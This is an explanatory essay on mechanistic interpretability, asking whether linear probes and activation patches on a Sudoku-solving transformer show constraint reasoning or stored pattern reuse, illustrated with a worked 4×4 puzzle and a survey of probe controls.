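# Do Linear Representations in Language Models Show Reasoning or Pattern Reuse?

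## Background on activations, probes and patches

Language models are neural networks that continue a text, or any other sequence of symbols, one item at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer these networks, and spend much of their time studying the numbers a network computes between input and output. They often find that a very simple classifier can recover facts about the problem the model was given from those numbers. Researchers disagree about what this shows about how the model reached its answer.

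In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a small network on worked solutions of Sudoku puzzles until it filled 98.4% of cells correctly on puzzles that were not in its training data. They then trained simple classifiers on the network's internal numbers. In the middle of the network, these classifiers identified without error which digits each row, column and box already contained. If the model correctly puts a 7 in an empty cell, and a classifier can recover from the model's internals which digits the row already holds, has the model reasoned its way to the 7?

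The network may have registered which digits the row ruled out and worked out what was left. Or training may have left it with many stored associations between familiar arrangements of digits and familiar next moves, in which case the information about the row is a by-product of those associations or something they use. Both accounts predict that the network will produce the correct digit, and both are compatible with the classifier's success.

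Current AI systems can solve hard problems. Anthropic reported in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that its model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Such a proof is correct whatever process produced it. The dispute is about the process, and how much of it researchers can establish from this kind of internal evidence.

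### A Sudoku small enough to do by hand

A 4×4 Sudoku has four rows, four columns and four 2×2 boxes, which makes twelve groups of four cells. A solver must fill the sixteen cells so that every group contains each of the digits 1 to 4 exactly once. Each requirement is a constraint, a condition that a correct output must satisfy. The following puzzle has four clues and exactly one solution.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
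|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | | 3 | |
| Row 2 | | 4 | | |
| Row 3 | 2 | | | |
| Row 4 | | | | 1 |

Take the empty cell in the top left corner. Its row already contains a 3, its column a 2 and its box a 4. The candidate set of a cell is whatever remains once the solver strikes out the digits in its three groups:

cand(r, c) = {1, 2, 3, 4} minus the digits in row r, in column c and in the box of (r, c)

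That leaves {1} for the corner cell. A cell with exactly one candidate left is a naked single, and the solver can fill it immediately. The cell to the right of the corner still has two candidates, {1, 2}, because its row excludes only the 3 and its column and box both exclude only the 4. Once the solver puts the 1 in the corner, only {2} remains. The solver can complete the whole puzzle this way, filling one naked single after another.

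To apply the rule anywhere on the grid, a solver only needs to know which digits each group contains. With twelve groups and four digits, that is 48 yes-or-no facts. Together they form a structured state, which describes how the parts of the problem relate to each other rather than just listing the digits in play.

A solver could also work without candidate sets by looking up the answer in a list of all 288 completed 4×4 grids. Only one of them agrees with the four clues above, and it has the same 1 in the same corner. The ordinary 9×9 puzzle has about 6.7 × 10²¹ completed grids, which no network could store, so any stored patterns would have to cover smaller pieces of the board and combine somehow. That makes solving from stored patterns harder to picture at full size, though it does not rule it out.

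### One forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and so is the Sudoku model. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The input is a sequence of tokens, which in ordinary text are words or pieces of words. Kniazev and Fijalkow gave their model 729 tokens, one for each possible placement (such as a 9 in row 3, column 5). A 4×4 version would need 64, and the puzzle above would enter as four tokens followed by a marker that closes the clues. The model outputs a prediction of the next token, which here is the next placement.

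The network first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. In the Sudoku model the list has 576 entries. From then on each position in the sequence carries a running list of that length, and the layers of the network modify it one after another. The running list is the residual stream, a term that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, did much to establish. The important thing about it is that layers add to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update, leaving out some technical details, as

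h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + f(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the stream at one position after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and f(ℓ) are the contributions of the layer's two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Any list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and position, including the stream itself, is an activation.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel (the Sudoku model has eight layers with eight heads each). Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, uses them to combine information from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the puzzle above, the 3, the 2 and the 4 that determine the corner cell are separate tokens. Only attention can bring them together at the position where the model predicts its next move.

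The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, 3,456 per layer in this model. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it reads from the stream, passes the sum through a function that stays near zero unless the sum is high enough, and then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the result, to the stream. This lets a neuron detect combinations. Suppose one quantity in the stream is 1 when the corner cell's row contains a 3, a second is 1 when its column contains a 2, and a third is 1 when its box contains a 4, and each is 0 otherwise. A neuron that adds the three quantities and subtracts 2.5 gets a positive sum only when all three conditions hold.

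After the last layer, the network multiplies the stream by one more table of weights to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the four digits for the corner cell were the only options and had logits of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the first would get a probability of about 0.97. Adding the same amount to all four logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Experimenters therefore tend to report how far an intervention moves one logit relative to another.

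Elhage and colleagues point out that because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, information persists there unless a later layer removes it. A fact about row 1 can therefore remain in the stream to the end of the network even if no later component uses it.

### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual working assumption about how a fact such as "row 1 contains a 3" appears in an activation, here a list of 576 numbers. Nelson Elhage and colleagues popularized it in a 2022 paper on toy models, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) quotes their version: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." A direction is a fixed vector with as many entries as the activation, and how far the activation extends along it represents the presence or strength of the concept. If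 the hypothesis holds for a concept, a weighted sum of the activation's numbers is enough to recover it.

The idea is older than transformers. In 2013, researchers noticed that in the word vectors of earlier language models, the difference between "king" and "queen" was roughly the difference between "man" and "woman", as though the models had a direction for gender. Park, Choe and Veitch later used such pairs to build a formal account in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Their account connects two uses of a direction, measuring a concept and changing the model's behaviour by moving an activation along it.

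Linearity matters beyond convenience because attention heads and neurons read the residual stream by taking weighted sums. If a weighted sum can recover a fact, the next component could pick it up in a single step.

People now use the linear representation hypothesis to mean several different things, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls it "not one hypothesis but a family". The strong form, that networks represent every feature they use as a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that networks represent some features as directions, is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that a feature that failed the test was never one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose dropping the general hypothesis and testing one claim at a time, each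 about a specific model, location in the model, feature and set of inputs, which is the form the Sudoku result already takes.

Structured state raises a further difficulty. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write the hypothesis as a plain sum, in which an activation h encoding concepts 1 to n is

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

with one vector c for each concept. A sum has no order. If the concepts are the bare numbers 2, 1 and 7, the total is the same for the sequence 2, 1, 7 as for 2, 7, 1. By the same token, adding vectors for "3", "2", "row 1" and "column 1" would leave it open whether the 3 is in the row or in the column. One remedy is to give each combination a vector of its own, so that "3 in row 1" is a single concept. Zhang and McCoy object that this multiplies concepts and hides how they are related, and for natural language, with its enormous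 number of words and grammatical slots, the objection has force. They propose instead to build each combination systematically from a vector for the item and a vector for its position. For Sudoku the simple remedy is affordable, since the 4×4 puzzle needs 48 vectors and the full one 243 (27 groups times nine digits). Those 243 combinations are the facts that Kniazev and Fijalkow's classifiers recovered without error.

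### Reading with a probe, intervening with a patch

The classifiers in question are linear probes. A linear probe for a yes-or-no fact f takes an activation x and returns a probability:

P(f = 1 | x) = σ(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as x, and w·x is the weighted sum found by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The number b shifts the threshold, and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w give the probe's direction.

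For example, suppose activations have two entries, f is "row 1 contains a 3", and training has given the probe w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. On one puzzle the activation is (1.5, 0.5). The weighted sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5, adding b gives 2.0, and σ(2.0) is about 0.88, so the probe predicts that the 3 is there. On another puzzle the activation is (0.2, 1.4). The weighted sum is 0.4 − 1.4 = −1.0, adding b gives −1.5, and σ(−1.5) is about 0.18, so the probe predicts that the 3 is missing. If the activations are plotted on graph paper, the straight line 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.5 separates those the probe labels "yes" from those it labels "no".

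To find w and b, researchers run the model on many inputs with known answers, record the activations, and adjust the probe until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. The model itself does not change. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their probes on 5,120 puzzles and tested them on 1,280 others. If a probe does well on new inputs, the fact is decodable from that layer, provided that controls guard against the probe learning to do the task on its own.

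Probes don't change the model's computation, so researchers have to intervene in it to find out whether it depends on an activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe one method in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers overwrite some of the activations in one run of a model with those from a run on a different input, then record how the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model receives "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter inserts an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". A shift in the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris" indicates that the inserted activation carried the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

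### Three claims

In the 4×4 puzzle, a successful probe for "row 1 contains a 3" supports the claim that this fact is decodable from the model's activations. The claim that the model uses the fact is stronger, because it requires the output to depend on the represented information in the way the concept predicts. For example, if an experimenter alters the activations so that they encode a 1 already present in row 1, the logit for placing a 1 in the corner cell should fall. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, note that detecting information in a representation does not necessarily explain how the model uses it to produce an output. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this the causal gap. Patching is the standard way to test for use, but *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*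 (2026) shows that, in idealised cases, patching one site at a time can miss interactions between sites.

The strongest claim is that the model uses a general rule to compute with the fact. In the puzzle, this would mean that the network gets from "3 in the row, 2 in the column, 4 in the box" to "1 in the corner" by steps that would work as well for other digits, other cells and arrangements of clues unlike any in its training. This is roughly constraint reasoning, while pattern reuse means producing the output from stored associations that each cover a limited family of familiar cases. Transformers can certainly store associations. Elhage and colleagues consider the limiting case of a transformer with no layers, which can at best reproduce how often one token follows another. In larger models, a similar direct path from input to output helps make "Obama" likely after "Barack".

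A model can use a fact without having a general rule for it. Suppose the network had a separate narrow rule for each cell in the grid, each tied to a handful of clue arrangements, and every rule read "3 in row 1" from the same direction in the residual stream. The probe would succeed, and a patch along that direction would change the output as expected, because every rule depends on it. Yet the model would have only a bag of heuristics, meaning many small rules whose outputs add up to the answer, rather than a general procedure for striking out candidates. It might fail on a board that none of the rules covered.

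Most existing schemes for classifying the evidence do not make this last distinction. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish behavioural, representational and mechanistic evidence, and count evidence as mechanistic if it shows that the model causally uses the information. Under either scheme, a network that applied one rule to every cell could be classified the same way as a network with a separate rule for each.

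## What reasoning about constraints means, and how it differs from reusing patterns

A network with one rule for the whole grid can give the same answers as a network with a separate rule for each cell, so definitions that distinguish them must refer to how they produce their answers. Constraint reasoning uses representations of the constraints' status to work out what the constraints allow, by steps that also apply to unfamiliar cases. The status of a constraint is what it currently rules out. For example, row 1 of the 4×4 puzzle already has its 3, so no other cell in that row can be a 3. Pattern reuse relies on stored associations for limited families of familiar cases. A family is familiar if the training data contained examples of it.

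Neither definition requires awareness or a written chain of steps. Both apply to single outputs rather than whole models, so a model could reason about one board and reuse a pattern on the next.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes a similar distinction, which *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) applies to neural networks. How a content-specific computation handles an input depends on the input's particular content, while a non-content-specific computation works the same way across inputs. Neural networks can do the second kind, though many people assumed they could only do the first. A well-known example is the induction head, an attention mechanism that continues a repeated sequence by finding the last place the current token occurred and copying whatever came next. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language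 Models*, point out that the induction head works as well for "Harry Potter" as for random tokens.

### Solvers that agree on every training puzzle

Three hypothetical solvers learn from the same set of 4×4 puzzles. Naked singles are enough to solve all of these puzzles. Each solver always fills the first naked single in reading order, so they make identical moves on the training puzzles. On the puzzle with the clues 3, 4, 2 and 1, they all begin by putting a 1 in the top left corner.

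The lookup table pairs every board in the training data with its next move, and chooses a move by finding the entry that matches the whole board. The local-rule solver has many rules, each of which checks three cells. One rule adds a vote for a 1 in the corner if there is a 3 in row 1, column 3; a 2 in row 3, column 1; and a 4 in row 2, column 2. The solver has rules only for arrangements that occurred in training. The elimination solver works out the candidate set of every cell and fills the first naked single.

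Now give all three the same internal copy of the board, made of 64 numbers. The number x(r, c, d) is 1 if the cell in row r and column c holds the digit d, and 0 otherwise. Whether row 1 contains a 3 is then a plain sum:

x(1, 1, 3) + x(1, 2, 3) + x(1, 3, 3) + x(1, 4, 3)

A legal row has at most one 3, so the sum is either 0 or 1. A linear probe with equal weights on these four numbers and none on the rest recovers the fact without error, and the same trick works for the other 47 facts about rows, columns and boxes. The entire structured state is therefore decodable from the lookup table, exactly as it is from the elimination solver. (A transformer receives the placements as separate tokens and has to gather them first, but gathering digits is not yet eliminating any.)

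The solvers behave differently once an experimenter changes the puzzle. The table gives each solver's first move after a single change to the original puzzle, assuming that the training data contained neither the changed board nor the changed arrangement around the corner.

| Change | Lookup table | Local rules | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a 4 in row 3, column 3 | No matching entry | 1 in the corner | 1 in the corner |
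| Swap the digits 1 and 4 in the clues | No matching entry | No matching rule for the corner | 4 in the corner |
| In the internal copy only, turn the 2 in column 1 into a 1 | No matching entry | No matching rule for the corner | 2 in the corner |
| Reverse the intermediate result "2 is ruled out in the corner" | No such result | No such result | 2 in row 2, column 4 |

For these three solvers, editing the internal copy of the board is equivalent to showing them a new board, because all three choose their moves by reading that copy. If the edited board were in the training data, the lookup table would also output a 2. Activation patching normally inserts activations from a run on another real input, so if that input was in the training data, all three solvers would pass the test.

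Intervening on a later step is more informative. The elimination solver computes which digits each cell can still take, an intermediate result that the lookup table and the local-rule solver don't have. If the experimenter makes 2 a candidate for the corner again, the corner has two candidates, so the solver moves on to the next naked single.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a solver had enough local rules to cover every naked single on every 4×4 board. Each cell shares a row, column or box with seven others. For the corner cell to be a naked single with the answer 1, the digits 2, 3 and 4 must each appear somewhere among those seven cells. They can do so in 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 arrangements. With one rule per arrangement for each of the 16 cells and four possible answers, the solver needs 13,440 rules. It would then find every naked single, so testing it on new boards couldn't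 distinguish it from the elimination solver.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) raised this problem for intelligence in general. He imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. Their machine searches the list for conversations that begin like the current one, picks one, and types its next sentence. It can reply sensibly to anything, yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

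The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large to build. Block put the number of conversations at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰, but replied that his argument needed only a logically possible machine. A later critic objected that the machine's lack of intelligence is due to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Neither objection applies to the 4×4 puzzle, where the 13,440 rules fit easily in a computer and the behaviour is faultless. If the complete rule set differs from elimination, the difference must be in the process. Under the definitions above, using the rule set is pattern reuse, however well it performs.

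Size matters for the networks that researchers study. In an ordinary Sudoku, each cell shares a group with 20 others and has eight digits to exclude, so the same count gives about 3.7 trillion rules. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network has 27,648 neurons, too few to have one for each rule, so if it works by local rules, they must be incomplete or share most of their parts. Block had earlier suggested something similar, that a modest number of stored conversations plus a "bag of tricks" might do as well as most people in a conversation test. Training history matters too, because if a network saw a tenth of the arrangements in training and ended up with correct rules for all of them, something more general than the individual examples must have produced the rules for the rest.

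A general rule can count as constraint reasoning even if a model learned it by imitating a solver. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network learned from worked solutions, and one might object that any reasoning in its moves belongs to the solver that wrote them. Block has a good reply to a related objection. He agrees that someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other shows no intelligence of his own. But if engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and problem solving, Block would credit the machine with the intelligence it showed, just as he credits people with abilities they got from their parents. So the question is whether the network copied the solver's moves or learned a method that it can apply beyond the worked examples. Beckmann and Queloz call a method that a model acquired in training crystallised understanding. Constraint reasoning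 requires only this, and not what they call fluid understanding, in which a model finds a new principle while working on a new problem.

The hardest case is a model that has a general procedure but uses it only when no shortcut applies. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes something close to this in transitive inference, where a subject learns that A ranks above B and B above C and must infer that A ranks above C. The researchers gave models orderings that reversed what they had already learned. Models that answered directly tended to follow their prior knowledge, and for items more than one place apart, they agreed with the new ordering less often than chance. Accuracy rose when models could take intermediate steps. With US states ranked by population, the language model Qwen3-32B used more reasoning tokens to compare states that were further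 apart in the ordering.

Both routes can also run at the same time inside a language model. Beckmann and Queloz cite work on syllogisms that found a circuit (a small group of components that do one job together) that handled logical form correctly but was outweighed by mechanisms that respond to content. Given the premises that all apples are "vegetations" and all vegetations are institutions, the model was less likely to accept that some apples are institutions than to accept an equally valid argument that all apples are fruits.

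A Sudoku network could be built the same way, with shortcuts for common arrangements and elimination for the rest. It would do well on unfamiliar boards because it uses elimination there. That success would show that the network can use elimination, but it would be wrong to conclude that it also fills familiar cells that way. This is the main reason for applying the definitions to outputs rather than to models.

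### Kind or degree

The number of parts a 4×4 solver needs suggests that reasoning and pattern reuse differ in degree. A lookup table for every board that leads to a valid solution has at most 288 × 2¹⁶ entries, or about 18.9 million, since each of the 288 completed grids can have any set of its cells blank. There are 13,440 three-cell rules, but 1,728 rules are enough if they refer to groups instead of cells ("the row has a 3, the column has a 2 and the box has a 4, so put a 1 in the corner"). A solver can instead check, for each cell and digit, whether any of the cell's groups contains the digit, and then place whatever digit is left. This takes only 64 checks, which a programmer would write as a single check inside a loop over the grid.

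At each stage there are fewer parts, and each covers more boards. It is hard to say where pattern reuse stops. Most people would say the version with 64 checks uses elimination, although each check still concerns only one digit in one cell.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, builds a general account on this idea. On his account, a system understands some property of its subject matter if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks the property without memorising it, if stable links connect that model to the subject matter, and if the system itself can use the model to derive predictions. He makes memorisation precise with the minimum description length principle, which measures a hypothesis H about data D by

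L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the length of the shortest description of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of what remains to be described once the hypothesis is known. Real compression requires the total to be shorter than a plain listing of the data. The lookup table is the limiting case, because its description grows with every training board. The description of the 64 checks stays the same length however many boards they solve.

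Freeborn notes that compression isn't enough, because a shortcut that works only on the training data also compresses that data. He therefore also tests for robustness, meaning that predictions should stay correct under changes that leave the relevant structure alone. In Sudoku, adding an unrelated clue should not change the corner's answer, and swapping two digits in the clues should swap them in the solution. On this account, a system understands more when it uses a shorter description and stays correct under a wider range of such changes.

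In neural networks, the difference between reasoning and reusing patterns seems to be a matter of degree, because, as *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* observes, their architecture does not strictly separate content-specific from general computation. Even if "does it reason?" has no sharp answer, researchers can still find out how many cases one component handles and whether a rule stops working outside the range of the training data.

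### The argument from structured state

Researchers who take decodable board states as evidence of reasoning rely on something like the following argument:

1. The structured state is decodable from the model's activations.
2. The model's output depends on that state.
3. The dependence follows the constraints across cases.
4. So the model reasons about the constraints.

Beckmann and Queloz retell a persuasive analogy from the researcher Kenneth Li. Two friends regularly play the board game Othello by a window, calling out their moves. A crow outside can hear them but not see the board. It begins to call out its own moves, and nearly all of them are legal. The friends find seeds on its perch, laid out in a grid that matches the current position. They rearrange some of the seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the rearranged position. It is then hard to argue that the crow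 is just repeating sequences of sounds.

The strongest support for the argument is that nobody supplied the grid. A model trained only to predict the next move has no instruction to represent a board, and a store of memorised move sequences has no use for one. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give this point a more general form. They approximated the activations of a range of networks, including seven large language models, with one equation:

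E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Each f is a vector for an item, such as a word, and each r is a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The tensor product ⊗ ties the item to its role by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. W and b stretch and shift the total to fit the network. When the researchers replaced a network's representation with the output of this equation, the network's behaviour barely changed. They could also edit the structure. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". An equation fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject still worked on such sentences.

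Memorised sequences would not explain any of this, but a bag of heuristics, which is another alternative to reasoning, can satisfy each premise. The local-rule solver meets the first premise because the probe finds the state in the solver's copy of the board. Freeborn cautions that a probe trained afterwards is not part of the system's own competence. Here the probe does the adding up, and the solver may never compute whether row 1 contains a 3. The second premise holds because every rule takes the board as input, and the third holds on every board that the rules cover.

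A compact state is unsurprising even in a bag of heuristics. If thousands of rules all depend on where the digits are, one shared, well-organised copy of the board is more efficient than thousands of partial ones. McCoy and colleagues show convincingly how networks store structure. Their equation describes what later layers receive, but does not establish whether those layers apply one rule to it or thousands.

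The third premise is also ambiguous. If "across cases" means the tested cases, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the rules might not cover the next board. If it means all possible cases, no experiment on a large domain can establish the premise directly, and the complete set of 13,440 rules would still satisfy it. So the argument is best read as an inference to the best explanation, whose strength depends on how well the experimenter has ruled out narrower mechanisms.

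Language models do use such mechanisms. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, whose study Freeborn discusses, found that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rather than by recalling memorised sums or using a general algorithm. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5. One pathway puts the sum at roughly 92, others compute that it must end in 95 and in 5, and their combined outputs produce the right answer, 95. Researchers have also found narrow rules in a model trained on Othello.

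Even philosophers who say that the Othello model understands something claim only a limited kind of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz credit it with understanding the state of the world, which they rank below principled understanding, where a model has a compact procedure for a whole class of problems. Their example is a small network that learned addition on a 113-hour clock by combining rotations, and correctly computed sums it had never seen. Freeborn says that the Othello model understands the game, but he uses a lower standard, on which a patchwork of local regularities can amount to partial understanding. He thinks deep learning systems usually understand things in this way, and calls this claim the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. He leaves causal understanding for later work, so his account will not satisfy sceptics who think that understanding requires correct predictions about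 interventions.

### Running a procedure, or only matching it

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, address the step that the argument leaves open, from matching an algorithm's answers to actually carrying it out. On their account, a network L implements an algorithm H if the two correspond under interventions:

τ(Run(L after i)) = Run(H after ω(i))

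Run gives the values of all the variables after a computation finishes. The map τ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates an intervention i on the network into one on the algorithm. Altering the network, running it and translating the result should give the same values as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that. For elimination, the algorithm's variables would include "2 is ruled out in the corner". Some part of the network has to correspond to that variable, and altering that part has to have the same effect as changing the variable. A collection of three-cell rules, on any straightforward reading, has no part that corresponds to it.

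Geiger and colleagues use two small circuits to show why it is hard to decide how much freedom τ should have. Both take two pairs of inputs and compute whether the inputs match in both pairs or in neither. One circuit checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. The other computes the answer from all four inputs in a single step, and also checks the first pair but doesn't use the result. An experimenter can recover both pair checks from either circuit. If τ may redefine the variables freely enough, even the single-step circuit counts as implementing the three-step algorithm, although "changing a variable" then means rewiring the circuit. With no restrictions on τ, the account becomes trivial because almost any network that solves a task counts as implementing any algorithm for it.

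Gualtiero Piccinini, Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi reject the account's starting assumption that computational explanation is a form of causal explanation. If they are right, control over a network's output would not show which computation it performs. Other critics follow Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation" and want an independent test of what the network's internal states represent. Geiger and colleagues discuss three criteria for representation: a state must carry information about something, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent it. The local-rule solver can meet all three of these sensible criteria, including the last. If its internal copy wrongly shows a 2 in column 1, its rules will give correspondingly wrong results.

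Geiger and colleagues accept a permissive notion of implementation but more strictly require an explanation to predict what a system will do in unobserved cases. Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike, meaning that both pairs match or both don't. If the child is comparing relations, replacing the faces with arrows should make no difference. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state for "same" represented, at best, sameness among the familiar objects. Likewise, if a Sudoku network's variable for "ruled out in the corner" works only for arrangements that appeared in training, it represents exclusion only within those arrangements.

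## What a linear probe can show

The argument from structured state begins with a probe that recovers the state, often with close to 100% accuracy. High accuracy alone is weak evidence about the model, because the input already determines the state and researchers trained the probe to find it. The labels may also coincide with something simpler than the concept the researchers had in mind.

"Row 1 contains a 3" illustrates the labelling problem, because the statement is more likely to be true on a fuller board. If the test boards range evenly from empty to full and the digits arrived in random order, a classifier that only counts the filled cells and answers "yes" above the halfway mark is right about 76% of the time. A probe could do as well on an activation that encodes only how full the board is.

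*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which internal features feed a probe for toxic text, and found that two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. One of them responds to strong expletives and slurs. The probe works, but much of its success might come from detecting offensive words.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made precise the point that the input already holds the answer. They measured what a representation R contains about a property T by the mutual information

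I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the representation. A network computes its activations from the sentence S alone, and processing cannot create information, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

The two sides are equal if no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is a mild assumption. The activations then contain the same amount of information about the property as the sentence did. In the same sense, the clues of a proper Sudoku contain its entire solution, and a powerful enough probe could extract the solution from the clues alone by solving the puzzle.

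Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe available, since a weaker one underestimates the information. That is right if the aim is to measure information, but finding out what the model has done requires measuring how much work is left before a later component can use the fact. Pimentel and colleagues call for a formal definition of this "ease of extraction". A linear probe gives a crude definition by allowing only a single weighted sum. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed a finer one, the length of the code needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

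### What each control excludes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy is the probe's own work. They studied part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag for all of the word's occurrences. The model cannot have represented these tags, since they did not exist when it was trained, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the tag of each word. The gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is the probe's selectivity:

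| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do about equally well on real tags, but the third column shows that the more flexible one does almost as well on nonsense tags. Its success on real tags is therefore hard to credit to ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. The control can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify each word.

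*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes. Selectivity works only if the random labels can be predicted from the same shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an activation from a written chain of reasoning would recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore used one control that gave each position a single random label and a second that shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, which shows that they picked up more than position. For the Sudoku probe, the corresponding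 control would shuffle labels among boards with the same number of filled cells.

A simpler control assigns a random label to each example. *To See or To Please* (2026) used it for probes that distinguished runs in which a vision-language model received the full image from "blind" runs. Probes trained on the real labels peaked at 99% or more, while those trained on random labels stayed at chance in every layer. A probe trained on random labels learns nothing that carries over to new examples, so it should score at chance on them unless test data have leaked into training. The control can therefore detect leakage, but it cannot show whether the real labels track the intended concept or a shortcut, because randomizing the labels removes their link to both.

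A probe can far outperform a shuffled-label control even when the model has learned no general rule. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes small models that learned which shape went with each of a set of nouns. Because the models had stored these pairs, a linear probe recovered the right shape for the trained nouns 99.2% of the time, compared with 11.5% with shuffled labels. But the models performed at chance on new nouns, where they had to apply the pattern behind the pairs.

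Probes can also be compared with probes trained on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes for the sentiment of film reviews on BERT, another early language model, and on 100 copies of it with random weights. Probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but none of their results were statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers gave results that were distinguishable from those on the random copies.

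A third experiment in that paper separated the contribution of the model's layers from that of its embeddings. Earlier work had found that linear probes can read the latitude and longitude of places from language models, and some people took this as a sign of a world model. In the small model Pythia-160M, a probe on the embeddings of the place names alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates (an R² of about 0.45). Passing the embeddings through layers with random weights lowered the R² to about 0.38. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network the difference from the random layers was statistically clear. Training the layers therefore improved the probe's results, but by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

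Training sometimes adds almost nothing that a probe can detect. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes on an untrained network scored within 0.036 of probes on the trained network for every chemical property, and within 0.005 for drug-likeness. Yet only the trained network could build good molecules, so the researchers reasonably concluded that their probes could not detect what training had achieved.

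The remaining control trains a classifier on the raw input, without the network. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models represent what a request requires, such as outside information, a calculation or a change to an external system. Each request had three yes-or-no labels, giving eight possible classes. On 920 test requests, linear probes on four models got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. Classifiers given only the text, as word counts, letter sequences or a general-purpose sentence embedding, were right 83% to 86% of the time, so most of the probes' accuracy could be achieved without the four models.

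Choo and colleagues then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, the user states how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists and then asks for that number, so the answer doesn't require live inventory data despite the title. The text classifiers fell to between 36% and 39%, and the probes to between 58% and 62%. The gap widened, which is good evidence that the models encode something beyond the surface cues those classifiers use. But the probes fell by more than 30 points, which suggests that they had relied on such cues too. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models use the information when they choose a tool.

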